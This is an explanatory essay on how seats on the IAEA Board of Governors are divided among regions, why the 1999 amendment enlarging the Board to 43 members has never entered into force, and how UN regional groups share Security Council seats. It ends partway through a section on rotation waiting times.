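# How Seats on the IAEA Board Are Shared Among Regions, and Why Its 1999 Enlargement Never Took Effect

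## The IAEA Board and the amendment that would enlarge it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Vienna and about 180 member states. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, a task known as safeguards. The American president Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech at the United Nations in December 1953, and it was established on 29 July 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force. A Board of Governors of 35 member states directs its work. In 1999 the membership approved an amendment to the Statute that would enlarge the Board to 43 states, but it has never taken effect.

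The Board is one of the IAEA's two policymaking organs. The other is the General Conference, which meets once a year and in which every member state has one vote. The composition of the two organs and the division of work between them were among the most controversial questions in the negotiation of the Statute, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition that draws on the Agency's archives. Many of the states that helped draft the Statute in 1956 wanted the General Conference to rank higher. Sixty years later, the United Kingdom was still insisting that the Board was "the Agency's highest policy-making body".

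### What the Board decides

On most matters the Board acts first and the General Conference responds. Under the Statute, whose text is in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Board submits the yearly budget, and the Conference can approve it or send it back with recommendations but cannot write its own. The Board appoints the Director General, who heads the staff, and the Conference must approve the appointment. The Conference can admit a new member state only if the Board recommends it. The Conference's own powers are chiefly to elect part of the Board and to approve amendments. Beyond these, it may discuss anything within the scope of the Statute but can only make recommendations.

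A Board seat is worth fighting over because Article XII.C gives the Board power to act on noncompliance. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy whatever noncompliance "it finds to have occurred", and reports the matter to all member states, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the Agency's assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. The report to the Security Council is more serious than these mild penalties, because the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

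Article XII.C of the Statute concerns states that receive help from the Agency or ask it to apply safeguards. Its reach grew with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and obliges each party without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The Board judges whether a state has complied with its agreement. The General Conference can express a view but cannot make a finding under Article XII.C. On the morning in 1999 when it approved the Board's enlargement, for example, it also adopted a resolution, with more than sixty sponsors, on North Korea's refusal to cooperate under its safeguards agreement.

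No state has a veto on the Board. Each member has one vote, and except on the budget and a few other questions, decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, so abstentions do not count. If all 35 members vote, 18 votes are enough to find a state in noncompliance. The quorum is two-thirds of the Board, or 24 members, so if only 24 attend, 13 votes are enough, or fewer if some abstain. On a Board of 43, a finding would take 22 votes if every member voted and 15 if only a quorum attended and all voted. Enlargement would therefore change how many votes a finding takes and, depending on who received the new seats, which states could supply them. States without a seat can observe the proceedings but cannot vote. Morocco's delegate said he looked forward to attending as an observer when his country's term ended in 1999.

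### Seats, areas and groups

The Board currently has 13 designated members and 22 elected ones. The outgoing Board designates states it considers among the most advanced in nuclear technology, "including the production of source materials" such as uranium. China has held a designated seat since 1984. The General Conference elects the other members, seeking a fair balance among regions. Angola won an elected seat in September 2026 for 2026–2028, as allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) reported.

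A designation lasts one year, but the Board can renew it every year without limit. An elected member serves two years and cannot be elected again for the following term. Designated seats therefore rarely change hands, while half the elected members leave each year. In the lists Mayhew reproduces, all ten states that received seats as the most advanced in 1957, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil and South Africa, held designated seats again in 1973. The Conference elected eleven states in 2025 (IAEA, 2025) and another eleven, including Angola, in 2026. Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a Chinese news item, lists the 2026 group.

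Article VI of the Statute divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia (MESA), South East Asia and the Pacific (SEAP), and the Far East. The United Nations has five regional groups of its own, so a state may be grouped with different countries in the two systems. The Republic of Korea, for example, sat on the first IAEA Board for the Far East, but in June 2026 it won a place on the UN Economic and Social Council as an Asia-Pacific state, according to Brazil Sun's *17 states elected into UN Economic and Social Council for 3-year term*. When the Conference approved the 1999 amendment, Estonia put on record its understanding that the decision had no bearing on areas or groups elsewhere in the UN system.

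The states in each area named in the Statute form a group, which decides among its own members whose turn it is to stand for an elected seat. The Statute does not list which states belong to each area, the IAEA's secretariat does not decide this either, and no group has to admit an applicant. A country can therefore belong to the Agency, pay its dues and vote in the General Conference, yet have no group that will nominate it. Diplomats in Vienna call such members arealess states, and Mayhew counted 12 of them in September 2026.

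### How the Statute changes

An amendment to the Statute must be approved and then accepted. The General Conference approves it by a vote of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Each state then accepts it individually by completing whatever procedure its own constitution requires and depositing a document of acceptance with the United States government, the depositary of the Statute. The amendment comes into force when two-thirds of all member states have accepted it. In 1984, for example, the Conference approved the amendment that provided for China's seat, but it did not have enough acceptances until the end of 1989.

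Delegations that abstain or stay away when the Conference votes on approval are not counted, but a government that never acts on acceptance has the same effect as one that refuses, because the threshold is a share of the whole membership. The number of acceptances needed therefore rises as new states join. An amendment that reaches the threshold binds every member, including those that did not accept it, whose remedy is to leave the Agency.

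Three amendments have gone all the way, and each of them enlarged the Board, which began in 1957 with 23 members.

| General Conference approved | Entry into force | Board size | Change in seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 31 January 1963 | 23 to 25 | Two more elected |
| 1970 | 1 June 1973 | 25 to 34 | Ten more elected, one fewer designated |
| 1984 | 28 December 1989 | 34 to 35 | One more designated |
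| 1999 | Not in force | 35 to 43 | Five more designated, three more elected |

The dates of entry into force come from the IAEA's *Statute* page. Mayhew gives 20 February 1963 for the earliest amendment, which is the date of the IAEA circular he cites for it, and 1990 for the amendment that concerned China. The Board reached 35 members in 1984, when China took its seat, five years before that amendment entered into force. The 1973 text allowed this because the number of designated seats depended partly on how many areas the nine most advanced states left unrepresented.

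The wait between approval and entry into force has grown each time, from a little over a year to under three years and then to more than five. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that easy approval does not guarantee quick acceptance. The 1970 amendment passed on a divided vote, 54 to 9 with 13 abstentions, and entered into force in less than three years. The Board had agreed to the amendment for China "unanimously and even without any discussion", but it took about twice as long to enter into force. One possible reason is that China already had its seat, so no government had cause to hurry.

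The Agency's membership has grown faster than its Board. According to figures that Egypt presented in 1983, quoted by Mayhew, 23 of 60 members had a seat in 1957, 25 of 75 in 1963 and 34 of 103 in 1973, a fall from 38 to 33 per cent. Today the Board has 35 seats for about 180 members, or less than 20 per cent. Enlarging it to 43 seats would raise the share only to about 24 per cent.

### The amendment of 1999

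The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999) would raise the Board from 35 seats to 43. Before it can enter into force, two-thirds of the member states must accept it. Under its paragraph K, the Board and the General Conference must also each endorse, by 90 per cent of those present and voting, a list that places every member state in one of the eight areas. Neither condition has been met.

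The list is easy to overlook because the IAEA's web page on amendments mentions only the acceptances, as though they were enough. A fact sheet from the IAEA's legal office more precisely describes acceptance by two-thirds as "a first step".

The Conference approved the text without a vote on 1 October 1999. The IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1999) shows that Iran, Syria and Iraq all objected to paragraph K before the President declared the text adopted. Iran's delegate pointed out that the whole enlargement would be blocked if the Conference failed to approve the allocation of states to areas. Still, the mood that afternoon was one of relief. In the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Plenary Meeting* (1999), Finland, speaking for the European Union, welcomed a "historic decision", and Pakistan urged governments to ratify early so that the work of the preceding years would not be wasted.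 The American delegate was glad, among other things, that such a time-consuming issue would now drop off the agenda, but it was on the agenda again in September 2025.

The dispute over areas can explain only part of the delay. On the day it approved the enlargement, the General Conference also approved an amendment to Article XIV of the Statute that would let the Agency budget for two years at a time instead of one. That amendment has no paragraph K and does not affect any state's seat, yet it is not in force either. The delay therefore has at least two causes, because governments are slow to accept any amendment and find it especially hard to agree which states belong in which area. Why has a change that the General Conference adopted without a vote not taken effect after 27 years? What could the founders of a new council, such as one for artificial intelligence, do differently when they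 write its charter?

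## How the UN regional groups share out seats

The United Nations faces the same problem as the IAEA on a larger scale, since its 193 member states compete for seats on councils that have room for only a fraction of them. Seats are scarcest on the Security Council. Five of its 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year. Five regional groups share the ten elected seats: the African Group, the Asia-Pacific Group, the Eastern European Group, the Latin American and Caribbean Group (GRULAC), and the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), whose "others" include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Israel. A state that wants a seat normally seeks its group's support before the Assembly votes, although the UN Charter does not mention the groups.

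### From private understandings to a fixed pattern

Allotting seats by region is older than the UN. In 1920 the Assembly of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, made geography its main criterion for choosing the elected members of the League's Council. From 1926 the League followed an unofficial pattern, with three seats for Latin America, one for Scandinavia, one for the Far East and so on. This used up every seat, so about a dozen member states that fitted none of the categories had little hope of election. Sam Daws, a consultant on UN affairs, reconstructed this history partly from diplomatic archives for a seminar report edited by Thakur (1999), *What is Equitable Geographic Representation in the Twenty-first Century*.

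Article 23 of the UN Charter requires the General Assembly to consider first what a state contributes to peace and security, and then "also" equitable geographical distribution. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed that order, and according to Daws he meant geography to come second. In practice, geography has decided how many seats each region receives, and a state's contribution or power has counted mainly in choosing among candidates from the same region.

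The Security Council had only six elected seats at first. Before the first election, in January 1946, the great powers privately agreed to give two to Latin America and one each to the Middle East, Eastern Europe, Western Europe and the British Commonwealth. The United States thought the formula covered only that first election, while the Soviet Union regarded it as a lasting gentlemen's agreement. Nobody had settled which states belonged in which category. China's delegate warned the Assembly that if a departing member's region always inherited its seat, states outside the favoured regions would never get one.

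During the Cold War, the United States promoted a broader definition of Eastern Europe, and Greece and Turkey won the region's seat at the expense of the communist states. New members from Asia and Africa, which had hardly any seats of their own, also sought it. In 1955 the Philippines and Yugoslavia competed for it through 36 rounds of voting before they agreed to serve one year each. By 1961 states from Africa, Asia and Latin America held five of the six elected seats.

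The Assembly first wrote a regional distribution of seats into a resolution in 1957, for its steering body, the General Committee. Asian-African, Soviet and Latin American states negotiated the resolution together and allotted seats to a new category, "Western Europe and other countries". The states in that category had not asked for it. Australia, Canada and New Zealand wanted to keep their Commonwealth seats, and France objected that the supposed European group "did not exist" and had never met with the others. The Western European and Others Group (WEOG) therefore began as a category that other states created for the countries left over.

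UN membership grew from 51 to 117 by 1965, and the share of Asian, African and Caribbean states rose from a quarter to about half. The General Assembly responded to this growth on 17 December 1963 with resolution 1991 A (XVIII), which enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15. The vote was 97 to 11 with 4 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Question of equitable representation on the Security Council* (1963). All four new seats were elected, which brought the number of elected seats to ten. The resolution gave five of the ten to African and Asian states, one to Eastern Europe, two to Latin America, and two to "Western European and other States".

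### What legal standing the groups have

The first paragraph of the resolution (UN General Assembly, 1963) amends the Charter by changing "eleven" to "fifteen" and "six" to "ten", and the Assembly sent those changes to governments for ratification. The regional pattern is in the third paragraph, outside the amendment. The number of elected seats is therefore set by treaty, while an Assembly decision divides them among regions.

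It therefore seems that the Assembly could redraw the division with another resolution, without waiting for any government to ratify it. There is a precedent in Resolution 1990, adopted the same day, which cancelled all earlier resolutions on the composition of the General Committee, including the 1957 pattern, and set a new one. The IAEA cannot do this, because its eight areas are written into the Statute and changing them requires an amendment.

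Resolution 1991 does not list the states in each region. Sievers (2016) writes in *Appointing the Next Secretary-General* that states join the groups voluntarily. This leaves room for disputes over membership. The United States belongs to no group, but it attends WEOG's meetings as an observer, and Sievers counts it with WEOG in elections.

The five seats for Africa and Asia are still formally a joint allotment, and only an understanding gives three to Africa and two to Asia. The UN press release on the 2026 election, *General Assembly Elects Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe*, described that year's two seats as belonging to both regions, with the "additional understanding" that each should receive one.

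A further custom reserves a Security Council seat for an Arab state. Jordan left the Council before the Six-Day War of 1967, and no Arab state sat there that year, but there has always been one since 1968. *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026), a guide by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, says that Africa and Asia take turns every two years to supply the Arab member, and that no record of the agreement is known. Recent elections have followed this pattern, with the seat going to Egypt in 2015, Kuwait in 2017, Tunisia in 2019, the United Arab Emirates in 2021, Algeria in 2023 and Bahrain in 2025. The turns match a rotation within Africa, where North and Central Africa alternate in one seat. When Central Africa filled that seat, with Equatorial Guinea in 2017, Gabon in 2021 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2025, the Arab member came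 from Asia. The custom in effect closes one election in four to the other Asian and Pacific states.

### How unequal the chances are

The 1963 pattern has stayed the same while the groups have grown at different rates. Eastern Europe has gained 15 members since 1991, after the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia broke up, but still has one elected seat. The membership figures below come from Security Council Report. The last column shows how long each group would take, under strict rotation, to give every state one two-year term, excluding the permanent members, which do not need elected seats.

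| Group | Members | Elected seats | Members per seat | Years for a full rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 3 | 18 | 36 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 2 | 27 | 53 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 23 | 44 |
| GRULAC | 33 | 2 | 16.5 | 33 |
| WEOG | 28 | 2 | 14 | 26 |

An Asia-Pacific state would wait about twice as long for an elected seat as a Western one. The Asia-Pacific Group would need four elected seats, instead of its current two, to match WEOG's ratio. The permanent seats widen the gap, because France and the United Kingdom are members of WEOG and the United States attends its meetings.

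States take turns much less evenly than they would under a strict rotation. Japan has served on the Security Council for 24 years and Brazil for 22. After the 2026 election, 59 states had never won a seat, according to a count quoted in PassBlue's *Five New Countries Elected to the UN Security Council's 2027-28 Term* (2026). The ratio of members to seats limits how many states in a group can serve, but which ones serve depends on how the group chooses its candidates.

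### The path to a seat

In even years the Assembly elects one state each from Africa, Asia-Pacific and GRULAC, and two from WEOG. In odd years it elects two states from Africa and one each from Asia-Pacific, GRULAC and Eastern Europe. A state whose term is ending cannot stand for the next one.

Each group then tries to agree on its candidates. The African Group, which has the most elaborate procedure, divides the continent into five subregions. In odd years, West Africa has one seat, and North and Central Africa take turns for the other. In even years, East and Southern Africa take turns. States in the subregion pick a candidate and send the name to the African Group in New York, whose committee on candidatures passes it to a committee of ministers at the African Union. Some governments bypass the group and apply to the ministers directly. The Union's Executive Council makes the final choice.

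No other group has written rules of this kind. GRULAC members have had an informal understanding since 2007 to avoid contests. The Asia-Pacific Group, which stretches from the Middle East to Polynesia, has no rota. Its smaller states often announce a candidacy many years ahead to establish a claim to a seat, while larger ones tend to declare closer to the election. WEOG members compete for seats, although the Nordic countries generally support one another's campaigns, as do Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By Security Council Report's count, seven of eleven WEOG elections since 2006 had more candidates than seats, compared with six of twenty in the Asia-Pacific Group.

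A government makes its bid official by writing to the state chairing its group that month, and the chair adds the bid to the group's chart of candidacies. The group may later endorse the candidate. Shortly before the election, the chair tells the President of the Assembly whether there will be a contest. Diplomats call it a clean slate when a group has exactly as many candidates as seats.

Endorsement helps a candidate but has no legal force. The Assembly's rules do not require nominations, so a state can run against its group's choice. Mauritius did so in 2000 and beat Sudan, which had the African endorsement. El Salvador did the same in 2019, entering days before the vote, and lost to Saint Vincent and the Grenadines by 185 votes to six.

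Even a clean slate goes to a secret ballot of the whole Assembly, and an unopposed candidate still needs two-thirds of the votes cast, or 129 if all 193 states vote. An unopposed candidate could fall short and face a new rival in the next round, but this has never happened. If a contested seat is still empty after the first round, up to three more rounds are held among only the leading candidates, two for each open seat. The next three rounds are open to any eligible state, including new candidates, and the cycle repeats until a candidate reaches two-thirds or withdraws.

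### The election of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, seven states stood for five seats on the UN Security Council. Two regional groups each put forward one candidate for one seat. It was Southern Africa's turn to hold the African seat, and Zimbabwe, which the African Union had endorsed in February 2024, won it with 182 votes. Trinidad and Tobago, backed by the Caribbean Community, won the GRULAC seat with 181. UN Geneva's *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever* (2026) also records a vote for Guyana, which was not a candidate.

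Austria, Germany and Portugal competed for WEOG's two seats. Portugal received 134 votes, Austria 131 and Germany 104. PassBlue put the threshold at 127, with 191 states taking part, so Portugal and Austria both won in the first round. Germany had already served six terms, twice as many as either winner.

The German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, partly blamed a late start. Germany announced its candidacy in 2019, whereas Austria declared its own 15 years before the vote. He also suggested that Russia had campaigned against Germany for supporting Ukraine, and that Germany's stance on Israel might have cost it votes. A few African diplomats told PassBlue that Germany's voting record on Palestine may have counted against it. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can check how much each of these mattered. States outside the group decided the result, since WEOG's 28 members could supply less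 than a quarter of the votes a winner needed.

In the Asia-Pacific Group, Kyrgyzstan faced the Philippines, which had served four times and had the endorsement of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Central Asian states supported Kyrgyzstan, which had never served. Kyrgyzstan led the first round by 105 votes to 85, too few to win, and won the fourth by 142 to 49. Security Council Report had noted before the election that governments may switch sides when their preferred candidate seems unlikely to win, and the Philippines' loss of 36 votes between the first and last rounds looks like an example.

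The choice also affected the two countries' neighbours. Central Asia had not had a member on the Council since Kazakhstan's term in 2017–2018, and ASEAN had not had one since Viet Nam's in 2020–2021. With one seat open for 54 states, the group could not satisfy both and left the decision to the Assembly.

### For and against clean slates

One reason for a regional group to settle matters internally is that contested elections can drag on. In 1979 Colombia and Cuba competed for a Latin American seat through 155 rounds of voting, from October until January, before Mexico won it as a compromise candidate. In 2006 Guatemala and Venezuela went through 47 rounds before Panama replaced them both. These cases are extreme, but even an ordinary contest can take years of campaigning, with special envoys visiting capitals to collect promises of votes, and unopposed candidates tend to spend less.

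Clean slates may also help small states, which find it harder to pay for a campaign. Sievers argues that regional rotation has made smaller states more likely to take part in leadership. Thakur wrote that Africa, as an exception, had devised "a reasonably fair and equitable rotational system", while contests in most other groups could be bitter and divisive. The two unopposed winners of 2026 fit this argument. Zimbabwe last sat on the Council in 1992, and Trinidad and Tobago in 1986.

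But the benefit comes from rotation, and a group can present a clean slate without rotating. Brazil won its 2022–2023 Security Council term unopposed, although it had served more often than any other state in its group. African states do not always wait their turn either. South Africa joined the Council in 2007, 2011 and 2019, and Nigeria returned in 2014 after leaving at the end of 2011. A state that wants to return early has to persuade others to step aside or run against them, and a large state is presumably better placed to do both.

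Larger countries don't always win contested elections either. In 2026 Germany lost to two smaller countries and the Philippines lost to a much smaller one. A single election is weak evidence, but it suggests that small states can win even when they face opponents.

The main objection to clean slates is that they leave voters nothing to decide. CIVICUS Lens, in *UN Security Council*, complains that candidates emerge and rivals stand aside within the regional blocs, so that elections "are often settled before they happen", and argues that this undermines accountability. The results listed by Security Council Report support that description. In six of the eleven elections from 2015 to 2025, including those of 2024 and 2025, no group had a real contest. Unopposed candidates in those eleven years received between 175 and 192 votes, whatever their record, so their totals are a poor measure of the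 support they would have had against a rival.

When a seat is contested, the Assembly sometimes rejects a candidate by a wide margin. In 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory, Slovenia beat Belarus for the Eastern European seat by 153 votes to 38. Judging by the Assembly's usual practice, Belarus would probably have won the seat if it had run unopposed.

Even in a contested election, voters may not judge candidates on merit. Candidates may offer development aid, or promise to raise or avoid particular issues once they are on the Council. Because the ballot is secret, they cannot tell whether the governments that accepted such offers voted as agreed. Until 2017 most candidates also handed out gifts on election day, even when they had no opponent. The Assembly then limited campaign material in the hall on that day to a single page of information.

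## How the Board's seats are shared now and under the amendment

Article VI.A of the Statute sets the rules for both the designated and the elected seats on the IAEA Board, and the 1999 amendment would replace the whole paragraph.

### How the Board arrives at thirteen designated members

Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology. It then adds the most advanced member from each of the eight areas that contains none of the ten. Three areas currently contain none, so the Board designates thirteen members in total, a number that does not appear in the Statute.

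The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists the members designated for 2025–26: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It does not separate the ten from the three, but most of the division can be worked out from the rule. An area with no member among the ten gets only one designated member, so any area with two or more must have them all among the ten. The ten therefore include the United States and Canada, the four Western European states, and China and Japan. Russia and India probably hold the two remaining places, which would make Brazil, South Africa and Australia the members added for their areas.

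The size of the Board therefore depends on a technical judgement. If the Board decided that Brazil had overtaken the Netherlands and belonged among the ten, Latin America would be represented there. The Board would then designate only twelve members, and its total membership would fall to 34. Western Europe would lose a seat and no other area would gain one, which may be one reason not to change the ranking.

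The Statute requires the Board to designate members at least sixty days before the General Conference, and in practice the Board does so in June. Eleven of the thirteen designated members stayed the same between 2025–26 and 2026–27, while Argentina replaced Brazil and Italy replaced the Netherlands. The designated members for 2026–27 can be identified by removing the 22 elected members from the full Board list in Daily Trust's *West Africa* (2026).

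Argentina and Brazil appear to be alternating between a designated seat and an elected one. Brazil won an elected seat in 2022, when Argentina was also on the Board (IAEA, 2022). Argentina won an elected seat in 2024, while Brazil stayed on as a designated member (IAEA, 2024). In 2026 they swapped again. The Statute bars an elected member from immediate re-election only "in the same category", so a state can leave an elected seat and take up a designated one on the same day. In this way Brazil has sat on the Board without a break since 2022, and Argentina since at least 2024. The other Latin American states are left with four of the region's five elected seats, because the fifth always goes to whichever of the two is not designated.

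Western Europe has a looser version of the same practice. France, Germany and the United Kingdom keep their designated seats, and the fourth has recently rotated every year. Belgium must have held it in 2024–25, because it sat on the Board that year and won an elected seat in 2025, and the re-election rule bars a state that has just finished an elected term. The Netherlands followed, and then Italy. A state can serve three years in a row by combining a designated year with an elected term, as Belgium did starting with the designated year and Italy did starting with the elected term.

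In areas where seats rotate, "most advanced" works more like an entry requirement than a strict ranking, and the states that meet it take turns. The change from the Netherlands to Italy in June 2026, for example, did not mean that Dutch nuclear technology had fallen behind Italy's.

When the Board made its designations for 2026–27, the European Union protested about Russia, which is designated every year. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), which eleven other states joined, including Ukraine and the United Kingdom, the EU accepted that the decision rested on Article VI.A.1. But it called it "unacceptable" that Russia, as a designated member, continued to violate the sovereignty and territorial integrity of another member state. It argued that membership brings obligations as well as privileges, and that the obligations weigh more heavily on designated members.

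Article VI.A.1 gives the EU little basis for opposing Russia's designation, because its only test is technical standing. The Statute allows the General Conference to suspend a member's rights and privileges by a two-thirds vote, but that is much more severe than not designating a state for one year. A majority of the Board could presumably decline to designate Russia if it were willing to say Russia was no longer among the most advanced members in nuclear technology. The EU did not propose this, and the claim would be hard to defend.

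### What counts as most advanced

States were already arguing about proof of technical standing in 1956, when twelve of them met to work on an American draft of the Statute that proposed a Board of 16. Five members would have held seats as the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five as principal producers and contributors of material, and the General Conference would have elected the other six. In its comments on the draft, Israel complained that no other major organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method", according to Mayhew.

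Much of the argument was about power. Burma feared that producers would acquire a monopoly, and India's delegate warned of a new "colonial situation" if a few industrial countries dominated the Board. Belgium, then one of the main producers of source material, replied that the Agency could not exist without producers and that they deserved seats as of right. Egypt argued that if superiority in atomic energy was to earn a state a seat, states that claimed it should have to prove it.

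The Statute that came out of these talks kept the test and left out any method of proof. The Board attempted one only in September 1999, when it approved a list of criteria from an expert group. The list appears in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1999), the report that the Board sent to the General Conference before the vote on enlargement. It has seven headings:

1. nuclear reactors
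2. source material and the fuel cycle (mining, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing, waste)
3. radiation protection and nuclear safety
4. research and development
5. nuclear applications, such as the use of radioisotopes in medicine and farming
6. contribution to international collaboration
7. safeguards and non-proliferation

Each heading has a set of indicators, which the experts marked by how measurable they were. Some are quantities, such as the number of power reactors, annual uranium enrichment capacity, tonnes of fuel reprocessed or patents filed. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country can manufacture major reactor components or has an independent safety regulator. The experts gave a third mark to indicators that would be difficult to evaluate in their current form.

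Two items on which views were divided have question marks beside them. One is a state's financial contribution to the Agency, which includes prompt payment of its dues and any voluntary gifts. The other is the whole heading on safeguards and non-proliferation, whose indicators include membership of the NPT, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and a commitment to universal nuclear disarmament.

The safeguards heading understandably caused trouble. Six of the thirteen states designated for 2025–26 would fall short on the indicator for comprehensive safeguards agreements: the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which do not need such agreements, and India, which has never joined the treaty. Nor does a clean safeguards record, or paying dues on time, make a country technically advanced. But the Board judges other states' compliance, so a government might reasonably want its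 permanent members to have good records of their own. During the 1999 talks, many delegations wanted to settle this by removing the question marks, while one view was that the disputed items should be removed instead.

Even the undisputed indicators would not produce a ranking, because the list gives them no weights. For instance, the list includes both total nuclear generating capacity, which favours large countries, and capacity per head, which can favour small ones. When the Board approved the criteria, it specified that they would serve as a reference, that not every criterion had to apply to every state, and that none would apply until the amended Article VI had entered into force. The amendment is not yet in force, so the Board currently designates its members without any agreed criteria.

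### Elected seats and floating seats

Allocating the elected seats requires less judgement than choosing the designated members. The Statute, as printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, assigns twenty of the elected seats by area: five to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and one each to South East Asia and the Pacific and to the Far East. North America has none because its only two members, the United States and Canada, are both designated.

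MESA, SEAP and the Far East also share one floating seat, and Africa, MESA and SEAP share another. The Statute names the areas that may fill each seat but does not require rotation, which is the areas' own practice.

Before each autumn's election, the President of the General Conference announces which seats are open. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (2007), the President's memorandum for that year, listed two vacancies each for Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe and Africa, one each for MESA and the Far East, and a floating seat open to the Far East, MESA or SEAP. The 2024 memorandum assigned the floating seat to Africa, so the areas had evidently agreed in advance which of them would fill it.

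On 17 September 2026 the General Conference elected Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden to the Board, Daily Trust reported. The result matches the pattern for even years, when Latin America fills three seats, Western Europe and Africa two each, and Eastern Europe, MESA and SEAP one each. The eleventh seat, the floating seat, went to SEAP, which is why both Malaysia and New Zealand won places.

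Election results from 2022, 2024 and 2026 show the floating seat rotating among the three areas that share it. In 2022, MESA had one regular vacancy but two winners, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. In 2024, Africa had two regular vacancies but three winners, and in 2026 the extra seat went to SEAP. A full rotation takes six years, so each area can expect to hold the seat a third of the time.

At the same session of the General Conference, there was also a dispute over a much less important seat, on the General Committee, which helps the President run the session and has no say over safeguards. According to Iran's mission in Vienna, the Conference elected Iran to the committee despite American efforts to prevent it. PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster, relayed this account on 15 September in *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026), and Express News, a Pakistani outlet, ran the story the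 next day in *ایران امریکی مخالفت کے باوجود آئی اے ای اے کی جنرل کمیٹی* (2026). The mission is a party to the dispute, and the second report adds little by repeating the story, so what the United States did remains uncertain.

If the account is right, Iran won a vote of the full membership the same month the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The two results are compatible because most of the states that vote in the General Conference have no seat on the Board, and governments can concede a place on a steering committee much more easily than a vote on safeguards.

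### What the 1999 text would change

The amended Article VI.A would fix the number of designated seats at 18 and give each area a quota of them. At present, the Board first identifies the ten leaders in nuclear technology worldwide, so its size depends on which areas they come from. Under the amendment, the eighteen designated members would still be described as the "most advanced" in nuclear technology, but states would be compared only with others in their area. An African state, for example, would need to be one of the two most advanced in Africa, regardless of how it compared with the fifth most advanced in Western Europe.

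The amendment would raise the number of elected seats from 22 to 25. Of the 25, 22 would belong to particular areas. Western Europe, Eastern Europe and MESA would share two more, and Latin America and Eastern Europe would share the last, presumably by alternating. The shares, some of which are fractions of a seat, came out of hard bargaining.

Where three areas share one seat, the table counts a third of a seat for each, and where three areas share two seats, it counts two-thirds of a seat for each. The designated seats in the "now" column follow current practice, since the Statute does not fix them.

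| Area | Now: designated + elected + floating | Average now | Amended: designated + elected + floating | Average if amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 + 0 + 0 | 2 | 2 + 0 + 0 | 2 |
| Latin America | 1 + 5 + 0 | 6 | 2 + 4 + ½ | 6.5 |
| Western Europe | 4 + 4 + 0 | 8 | 4 + 4 + ⅔ | 8.67 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 + 3 + 0 | 4 | 2 + 3 + 1⅙ | 6.17 |
| Africa | 1 + 4 + ⅓ | 5.33 | 2 + 5 + 0 | 7 |
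| MESA | 1 + 2 + ⅔ | 3.67 | 2 + 3 + ⅔ | 5.67 |
| SEAP | 1 + 1 + ⅔ | 2.67 | 1 + 2 + 0 | 3 |
| Far East | 2 + 1 + ⅓ | 3.33 | 3 + 1 + 0 | 4 |
| Total | 13 + 20 + 2 | 35 | 18 + 22 + 3 | 43 |

Eastern Europe would gain the most, a little over two seats, followed by MESA with two and Africa with one and two-thirds. These three areas would take almost six of the eight new seats. No area would lose seats, but some would hold a smaller share of the Board. Western Europe and North America together would fall from 29 per cent to 25, and Latin America would fall from 17 per cent to 15 even though it would gain half a seat.

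The amendment would also raise the share of designated members on the Board from 37 to 42 per cent. Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, MESA and the Far East would each get one of the five additional designated seats, and North America and Western Europe would get none.

Some of these seats would mainly formalise existing practice. With two designated seats for Latin America, Argentina and Brazil could both sit permanently without either taking an elected seat. The third Far Eastern seat would probably suit the Republic of Korea, which has had to stand for election and finished one elected term in 2007. Other countries in both regions would also benefit, because they would face one fewer strong competitor for elected seats.

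The amended paragraph also drops the sentence that bars an elected member from immediate re-election. If the amendment enters into force, a state could serve consecutive elected terms as long as its group kept nominating it and the Conference kept electing it. Making states take turns would be left entirely to the groups. The omission is odd, because the Board had agreed to keep the Statute's existing language as far as possible. But the sentence was already missing from all four drafts that the Board forwarded to the General Conference in September 1999, so leaving it out was not a last-minute mistake.

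### How long a state waits for its turn

During the talks of September 1999 delegations worked from tables that compared the rival proposals area by area. They survive in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1999), a record of the Board's debate. One column gives the average rotation for elected seats, in years. The formula is not printed, but this one reproduces the figures:

waiting time = (members of the area − designated seats) ÷ (elected seats + shares of floating seats)

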